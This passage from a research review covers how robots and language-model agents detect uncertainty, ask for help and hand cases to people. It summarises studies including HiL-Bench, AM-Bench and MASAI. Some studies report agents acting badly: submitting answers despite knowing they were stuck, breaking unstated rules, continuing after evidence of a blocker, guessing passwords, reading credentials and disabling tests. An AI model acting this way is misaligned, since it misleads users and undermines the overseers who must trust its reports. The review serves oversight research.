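In simulation, KnowNo came closest overall to a target success rate of 85%, with 200 trials per method in each of three settings. Ren and colleagues also used a real robot arm that sorted toy food, with a target of 75%, to compare KnowNo with a simpler rule that kept the most probable options until their combined probability passed a threshold. They ran 50 trials of each method.

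| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |

KnowNo reached its target but needed help in nearly every trial, partly because the researchers deliberately made the tasks ambiguous. For example, they told the language model only some of the user's food preferences. Such ambiguity tends to spread the model's probability over several actions, which makes its uncertainty detectable. The trials are therefore good evidence that the method handles cases where the model is uncertain, but weak evidence about confident errors.

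A badly calibrated model doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but makes the robot ask for help more often. In a set of kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 favoured the last two options on the list regardless of their content. KnowNo still met the target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with a Google model. If the model gave the correct action a probability of only 0.01 in 20% of the calibration scenes, the threshold would fall to 0.01 or lower, and the robot would ask almost every time.

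The guarantee fails when new scenes differ from the calibration scenes. Suppose the correct action survives in 90% of ordinary scenes and 40% of scenes with an unusual appliance. If 10% of the calibration scenes have an unusual appliance, the overall rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40%, or 85%. In a home where half the scenes have one, the rate falls to 65% with the same model and threshold. The calculation cannot estimate the rate for an appliance that was never in the calibration scenes.

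The proof also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person always answers correctly. If the description calls both bowls "bowl" and doesn't mention the metal, the model's input is aliased. Ren and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations and suggest that later versions account for errors in perception and in human answers.

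### Failure detectors for newer robots

Since KnowNo, many robot researchers have moved to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. These models don't choose from a short list of actions, so researchers have looked for other warning signals.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two such signals and needs no recorded failures. The first is a Mahalanobis distance that measures how unusual the model's last-layer features are compared with its training data. The second measures how much the model's successive plans disagree. Each plan is a short sequence of movements that overlaps with the next. If the robot plans to move its hand left over the next second, then a moment later plans to move it right over much of the same period, the overlapping parts disagree, which is a sign of hesitation. A robot that moves smoothly towards the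 wrong object won't trigger the second signal, so only the distance signal can help, and only if the features look unusual.

Other detectors use probes of the model's internal activations. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used them to monitor π0.5, an openly available model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in simulated and real tasks. The probes detected failures as well as or better than monitors that use a separate vision-language model, and also compared well with methods that need recorded failures for training. Monitoring progress can in principle catch a confident error, because a robot can move without hesitation and still get no closer to its goal. However, some errors affect progress only after they have caused damage.

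*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a probe on the part of each recording just before a failure. At the same rate of false alarms, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned rival. The method also sets limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. When the robot moved to tasks that were not in the training data, these limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the rival methods. Limits set on familiar tasks can therefore fail often on new ones, and even in the best case this method's limits failed in about one run in seven.

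These comparisons pool different kinds of failure, so they don't show how many of the detected failures were confident errors. Researchers could find out by recording how consistent the robot's planned movements were before each failure, then reporting detection rates separately for the consistent cases.

False alarms also matter more as a robot improves. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failing runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful ones. If the robot fails in 20 of 100 runs, the detector gives 16 true alarms and 4 false ones. If retraining cuts the failures to 2 in 100, the detector gives about 1.6 true alarms and 4.9 false ones. Three-quarters of the alarms are now false, although the detector's error rates haven't changed.

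### Retraining on corrections

Physical Intelligence says that demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method, RECAP, which adds corrections and practice to demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.

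A second model, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The program judges the robot's actions by their advantage, which is the drop in predicted steps remaining minus the number of steps taken. If the prediction falls from 100 to 70 over 10 steps, the advantage is +20. If it rises to 120 instead, the advantage is −30. The robot's model trains on all the data, with each action labelled "positive" or "negative" according to whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. When the robot later works alone, the program prompts the model for "positive" actions.

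This judgement comes from how attempts ended, so it doesn't depend on the robot's confidence. If the robot repeatedly makes the same mistake without hesitation, the value function can learn from the failed attempts to give that mistake a low score. But this only works if somebody recognizes the failures and they don't destroy the robot.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso, it more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. These gains come from corrections and autonomous practice together, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues describe corrections as useful mainly for fixing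 large mistakes and showing the robot actions it would not have tried. Corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed, and intervening disrupts the task.

RECAP labels every human correction "positive", which assumes that experts always correct well. *BEE* (2026) drops this assumption and trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how much such corrections vary in each direction. The robot then stays close to the person's correction in directions where people are consistent and has more freedom elsewhere. Each direction is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so if corrections have a standard deviation of 0.5 mm vertically and 5 mm sideways, the vertical direction counts 100 times as much. On three real tasks that required precise movements, average success was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods, and the robot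 also needed the fewest interventions.

*PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take products apart, describes several other methods researchers have tried for learning from corrections. Some give priority to the corrected parts of a run, and others turn each correction into a comparison between a worse action and a better one.

### Whether corrections carry over

A correction shows what to do in one situation, but not which feature of the situation made the correction necessary. If a person moves a robot's hand two centimetres to the left before it closes a lid, the reason might be the lid's position, its shape or an obstacle nearby. *OopsieRecover* (2026) points out that most methods treat a correction as another situation-action pair, so they need many corrections in similar situations before the robot can generalize.

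In *OopsieRecover*, the person instead describes the intended behaviour in words as well as demonstrating it. A vision-language model uses the description, the scene and the recorded movements to suggest what the correction was about, and the method limits the correction's effect to relevant situations. This limit matters for blind spots because a correction applied too widely can cause new errors, such as a car learning to pull over for every white van.

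With five to eight corrections per task, progress on three real tasks averaged 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The improvement carried over to object positions, objects and scenes that the corrections had not included. This is the most direct evidence that a few corrections can help in new situations, though the progress measure gives credit for unfinished attempts.

Results from commercial robots are harder to interpret. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave, a partner whose robots handle laundry, to its model's initial training halved interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. The comparison covers all of Weave's data, so it doesn't separate the effect of corrections from that of other examples. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that the company's later model can do tasks absent from its training data, including folding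 laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data. If so, broader training may remove some blind spots before anyone has to correct them. But the model would be recombining skills it already has, which doesn't show that a correction for one kind of danger helps the robot recognize another.

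## Tests of whether language-model agents ask for help

A software agent built on a language model can have all the skills a task needs and still do it wrong because nobody told it what they wanted. For example, one user who asks for a racing team's "quick pit stops" may mean stops under 25 seconds, while another means stops under 30. The requests are identical, so this is a case of aliasing, and more training won't reveal which cut-off applies. A robot that misses a hazard usually lacks a sensor or the right training, but this agent lacks a fact that the user knows and could supply if asked one question. Agents often make a plausible guess instead, and the result can run without errors and look finished.

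Unlike a car that can't tell an ambulance from a van, the agent can recognize that it is missing information. The phrase "quick pit stops" implies a cut-off but doesn't give it. An agent may still fail to notice that a fact is missing, or it may notice and carry on anyway, and these two failures need different remedies.

### Hiding information in ordinary tasks

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks from existing tests and hid information that an agent would need. Half the tasks are repairs to real software, and half are questions that the agent must turn into database queries. Annotators gave each task three to five gaps, called blockers, for a total of 1,131:

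- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for quick pit stops without a time limit.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question asks about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently.
- **Contradictory information (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Each blocker has a single correct answer, which the agent can't find by searching or guess from common practice. A missing retry count doesn't qualify, for example, because an experienced developer would assume three. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

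Most blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

The agent asks questions through a tool that stands in for a person. The tool uses another language model to compare each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Broad questions get no answer, and one question can resolve only one blocker. In a check, the model accepted 91% of the questions that people judged relevant, so agents probably lose a few points when it rejects good questions.

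Ask-F1 is an F1 score in which precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. An agent that asks five questions and resolves three of four blockers has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an Ask-F1 of 0.67. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a higher recall, 0.80, but a precision of 0.08 and an Ask-F1 of about 0.15.

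### Scores with and without the missing information

Trinh and colleagues ran four models in the same software and counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: passed with all information | Database: passed when it had to ask | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: passed with all information | Software: passed when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
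|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The pass rates fell by 51 to 81 percentage points, which makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent can't pass a task until it has resolved every blocker. If an agent had a 60% chance of asking about each of four blockers, independently, it would ask about all four only 13% of the time. Recall is a fairer measure of how often the agents noticed a blocker. On the database tasks, it ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6.

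The paper's leaderboard adds six models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5. GPT-5.5 has the highest overall pass rate, at 29%. It passed 32% of the software tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4. Some of that gain may come from better programming, but GPT-5.5 also asked about more of the gaps, with recall rising from 27% to 55%.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per database task, though each task had about four blockers. More than half of its questions were relevant, so its main problem was asking too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them were relevant.

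To find out why runs failed, Trinh and colleagues had another language model classify more than 3,600 of them. On the database tasks, between 76% and 89% of the two GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs. Access to the question tool hardly changed the pattern, which suggests these models usually didn't notice the gap in their knowledge.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports this behavior in 45% of the model's "alignment" failures, where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up. That was nine of 20 runs in which the agent had no way to ask for help. When it had the question tool, the figure was eight of 20. The failure does occur, but 20 runs are too few to show how common it is.

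### Training agents to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the problem to training, which mainly teaches language models to answer questions rather than to judge when they need more information. To test whether more training could correct this, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain.

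The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a successful question therefore adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of success is above 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. Designers who want fewer interruptions could increase the penalty.

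Training improved the model's precision and recall in both domains. The model also passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. Training only on database tasks improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, but both gains were smaller than those from training in the same domain.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer between domains supports this, but every task in training and testing had at least three blockers, so the model may simply have learned that there is always something to ask about. Researchers could test this by adding tasks without blockers and counting needless questions. The test sets were also so small that each task accounted for more than 3 percentage points of the score.

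Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give separate rewards for the decision to ask and the quality of the question. With prompting alone, models in their experiments either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore adds a bonus or penalty based on labels that mark which queries are ambiguous.

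A question's score is how much the user's reply raises the log-probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A vague question whose reply leaves the probability at 0.2 scores 0. The method requires training queries with known answers, so the agent can learn only the kinds of ambiguity that somebody has already labelled.

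### Gaps that don't stop the work

A HiL-Bench blocker always prevents a correct result. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests gaps that don't stop the agent from finishing. It adapts 48 practical computer tasks by removing parts of the goal, the context or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it may open), or by making those parts ambiguous.

The study tested five newer models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are programs that give a model context and carry out its actions, for a total of 20,160 runs.

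Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. One scheduling task, for example, left out a rule against opening certain material, so an agent could open it, produce a correct schedule and see no sign that anything was wrong.

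It may seem unfair to fault an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it, but the user still bears the consequences.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run that contained a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, agents would have finished some of the work they left incomplete, but most of the constraint violations would have remained. The estimate changes only runs that contained a question, so agents must have broken most of the missing rules in runs where they asked nothing.

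How often agents asked for help varied more between harnesses than between models. This qualifies Trinh and colleagues' claim that poor help-seeking is a property of the model, because they ran every model in the same harness. A company that changes the harness should therefore retest how often the agent asks for help.

In both benchmarks, the researchers had to know the missing fact to hide it. In real work, the user may not have decided what counts as a quick pit stop, or may not realize a rule is needed until the agent has done damage. In those cases no prepared list contains the answer, and the agent may have to describe the problem before the user can see it. Recall on planted blockers may therefore not carry over to gaps that neither the user nor the researchers foresaw. HiL-Bench also doesn't measure how often gaps occur in ordinary work, because its annotators put several in every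 task.

### When the agent knows how often it is right

An agent that knows its answer may be wrong still has to decide whether to act on it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight models make this decision, none of them a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The tasks came from records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for driverless cars, served as a check.

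After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. A handover takes human labour, but acting on a wrong prediction is worse. By Chow's rule, if an error is four times as bad as a handover, the model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first measured how cautious each model was when it had a reliable guide to its accuracy. Each prompt included a clue, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. They then estimated the accuracy at which the model would hand over half its cases. The last column below shows how many times as bad as a handover an error would have to be for this threshold to be the right one.

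| Model | Handover threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% comes from extending a straight line through the results, and means that the model would hand over most cases even if it were always right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The prompts in this test didn't state the costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself, but a company that replaced GPT-5 nano with GPT-5 mini would get a much less cautious system without changing any instructions.

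The researchers then removed the clue and used each model's handover rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5 mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate ranged from 38 points too low in one loan condition to 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition.

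The next table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and handing over when an error counted as four times as bad as a handover. All the prompts included the clue.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Model reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples showing how to read the accuracy from the clue, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a handover. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

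Without the clue, however, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. It had learned to act on an error rate it was given, but not to estimate one itself. Nobody supplies the error rate in a blind spot, so this training would help there only if some other signal could provide it.

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) let a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model hand a task to a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its answer. In this small experiment, the option to hand off raised accuracy from 62% to 75% with about the same number of generated tokens, but confident errors were still the main weakness.

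### Persisting after the evidence is in

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied coding agents that run into an obstacle they can't remove. They introduced twelve kinds of fault into the computer environment of 102 solvable repair tasks. Six, such as a read-only source folder, persist until the agent gets outside help. Three let the agent make its repair but not test it, and two clear when the agent tries again. In the last, the reported bug is already gone.

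For each fault, the researchers listed what an agent would have to observe before it had enough evidence about the problem. With the read-only folder, the agent might see that its edit failed, that the administrator's account owns the folder, and that the system refuses to change the permissions. A program marked the step at which each run reached this point, so any later action could count as persistence and any earlier handover as premature.

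Chen and colleagues ran eight models with a limit of 80 steps. In the basic version, an agent could already stop and report that it couldn't verify its work. The other version added a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions to use it for lasting problems. The table covers the persistent barriers.

| Measure | Without the handover tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps until the evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
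| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.9% | 0.7% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. On these barriers, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18% of its runs without the tool.

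A run's record can contain enough evidence without the model having put it together. The tool's effect helps to distinguish this failure from a failure to act on the evidence. Agents gathered the evidence just as quickly with the tool as without it, but then stopped much sooner, so in many runs the model could evidently use what it had seen once the instructions made a handover acceptable. The share of runs that reached the limit fell most for Kimi K2.5 (by 73 percentage points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 65).

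Qwen3-Coder 30B seems to have had more trouble connecting the evidence, and it used the handover tool in only 20% of runs with persistent barriers. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor, a program that detects telling combinations of failures and prompts the agent to review what it can still do. On 102 new tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs that ended in a handover from 16.3% to 42.5%. With a script removing the obstacle after each handover, it also raised the share of successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults hardly changed. The monitor's rules describe known patterns of failure, so it may miss a new kind of obstacle.

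The tool also led a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed the task over without a repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. This loss is small compared with the reduction in persistence, but it would grow if most faults in practice were temporary.

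A handover must also tell the person what to do next. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the messages without seeing which model had written each one, and rated 74% sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Terra rated its own messages highest, at 92%, so a check by human engineers would be valuable.

### Several agents and one person

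Even a well-judged question can do harm if it delays a more important one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which several agents can send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period it can either search the records for that fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, questions and answers all carry penalties.

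Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the fact, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, and after five failures the next search has only a 2% chance of success. If finding the fact would save 3 units of time and effort spent on waiting and answering, and each search takes 0.1 units, another search is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3.3%. An agent that is already waiting for an answer should therefore keep searching until it finds the fact or has failed five times, and withdraw its question if it finds the fact.

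An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the person has a 50% chance of having to answer an agent that acts optimally, and adding one unit of work raises that chance to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

The best order for answering questions depends on the whole queue, so no priority score calculated from each task alone can always give the right order. For example, suppose the person is always available and task A is more urgent than task B. A's agent has a 75% chance of finding its fact by searching, while B's agent has a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches,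 because a successful search will leave the person free for the third task.

The exact solution takes too long to compute when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues approximate it using pairs of tasks. They calculate how much the total cost rises when each pair shares one person instead of having one each, then add these increases to the tasks' separate costs. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task.

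They also tried the policy with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers for a purchasing manager whose answers were scripted. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy saved an average of 11% compared with one that ignored the competition for the manager's time. But the trial covered only ten sets of tasks, and the savings had a standard deviation of 27%, so the simulations are stronger evidence.

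In the mathematical model, agents never act on a guess, each agent knows from the start which fact it lacks, and the person's answers are always right. An agent that has filled a gap with a confident guess would never join the queue, however well the policy manages it.

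## Studies of the people who receive flagged cases

Wang, Liu and Wang assumed that the person always answers correctly, as Ren and colleagues did for robots that ask for help. Real people take time to respond, and they sometimes examine a dangerous case and pass it as safe. Whether a handover is worthwhile therefore depends on how often people are wrong about flagged cases under working conditions, which is the *q* in the rule *p* − *q* > *A*/*E*.

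### How quickly drivers take over

Some cars drive themselves, but the driver has to take over when they reach their limits. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the car's takeover request, or from the start of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times they collected had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

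The table shows how average takeover time changed when experiments compared two conditions.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the car's limit | Less time | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 |
| Looking at something else, hands free | No other task | +0.29 |
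| Request from the car | No request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 |
| Alert by sound or vibration | Visual alert only | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each come from five or fewer experiments. At 30 metres per second, holding a device adds about 40 metres to the distance the car covers before the driver responds. Drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time, so the average response time partly reflects how much they hurried. In *Highly automated driving*, working memory was the main factor in whether a takeover succeeded.

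Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. On average, these recommendations left 6 seconds after the driver's first action. A driver who has touched the brake may still not understand the scene. Some drivers need far longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will give them too little. But drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

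Real cars can give much less warning. In vehicle tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before drifting out of their lane, which is shorter than even the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

A car that is confidently wrong doesn't issue a takeover request. Takeover times exist only for drivers who took over, so they can't show how many drivers would have missed the hazard entirely. Among those who did take over, the table suggests that drivers who have to spot the hazard themselves are 0.58 seconds slower.

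### Questions to a remote assistant

A person helping a driverless car remotely has more time to respond if the car has already stopped. According to the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a remote operator receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle and then assesses the scene. These steps would take far too long in an emergency at high speed. When the car is stationary, a slow response mainly causes delay, although a car blocking a junction or a fire engine can still do harm.

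The operator also starts with less knowledge of the situation than a driver in the car, who may have seen the last few seconds of road. A remote operator may have been dealing with another vehicle. One of the experts said that remote operation pays only if operators do other work, such as monitoring the fleet, while they wait. Requests can then arrive together. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided automated cars past road works, with up to four requests at once. If each request takes 30 seconds and the operator handles them one at a time, the fourth car waits 90 seconds before anyone looks at it.

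When a car has stopped, an accurate answer usually matters more than a fast one. A person who isn't rushed can still be wrong, as a remote assistant was about a school bus in Austin, Texas.

### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

People's attention declines when they watch for a long time and little happens, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they learn to expect nothing. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of checking it independently. Alarm fatigue occurs when people have had many false alarms and stop examining each new alarm carefully.

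A detector can seem accurate and still create the conditions for all of these. Suppose one case in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 95% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 cases, it gives

- 95 true alarms from the 100 dangerous cases, and
- 4,995 false alarms from the 99,900 safe ones.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

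A less sensitive detector could therefore prevent more harm. Suppose the person becomes careless and recognizes only half of the dangerous cases among the 5,090 alarms, or about 48. A second detector catches 80% of dangerous cases with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, giving 80 true alarms and about 500 false ones. If the person has time to examine these properly and recognizes 90% of the dangerous cases among them, they find 72. The two recognition rates are invented, but the example shows why designers need to measure them at the alarm rate they plan to use.

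Software agents can produce the same overload by asking for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users repeatedly approve an agent's requests and stop paying close attention to them. Users must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe while pursuing their own goal. The paper's argument rests on earlier research, not a new experiment, but it is a reason to include routine permission requests when measuring the burden on users.

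### Checking a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people catch errors that come with no warning. Each of the 36 participants knew Python and did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions.

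Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that sends a case to a second person only when the first is unsure would therefore miss most of these failures.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one, but many checks could not have exposed the defect. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

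In 35 cases, a participant produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognized what it meant in 30 of those cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. So participants most often failed because they never produced the decisive evidence, though a few produced it and misread it.

Seeing an obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a single success can restore trust, but only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

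Two-thirds of the tasks contained defects, far more than a good agent would produce. If people miss more when errors are rare, 39% may be too optimistic for everyday work. But some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were higher. Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and those who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, note that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

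### Routing breast scans by score

Much larger studies of sending cases to people by score come from medicine. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, two radiologists read the 7.2% of scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

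*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening was due.

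| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false positives. The extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, but the trial did not prove that the new procedure reduces interval cancers.

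MASAI is strong evidence that a score can direct people's attention well. However, radiologists in the trial also saw the scores, and for scans that scored 8 or more they could see marks on suspicious areas, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from routing alone. Researchers could measure that by using the score to assign second readers without showing anyone the score or the marks.

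The displayed scores were meant to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias" because a high score should make radiologists less likely to overlook a cancer, and a low score should make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The effect relies on people responding to how common a target is, but it helps only when the score is right.

### Cancers with low scores

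The AI makes a confident error when it scores a cancer as low risk. The low score reduces the patient's protection by removing the second reader and leading the remaining one to expect no cancer. In MASAI, a single radiologist still read each low-risk scan, whereas nobody has the chance to check a case that a car handles itself because its confidence is high.

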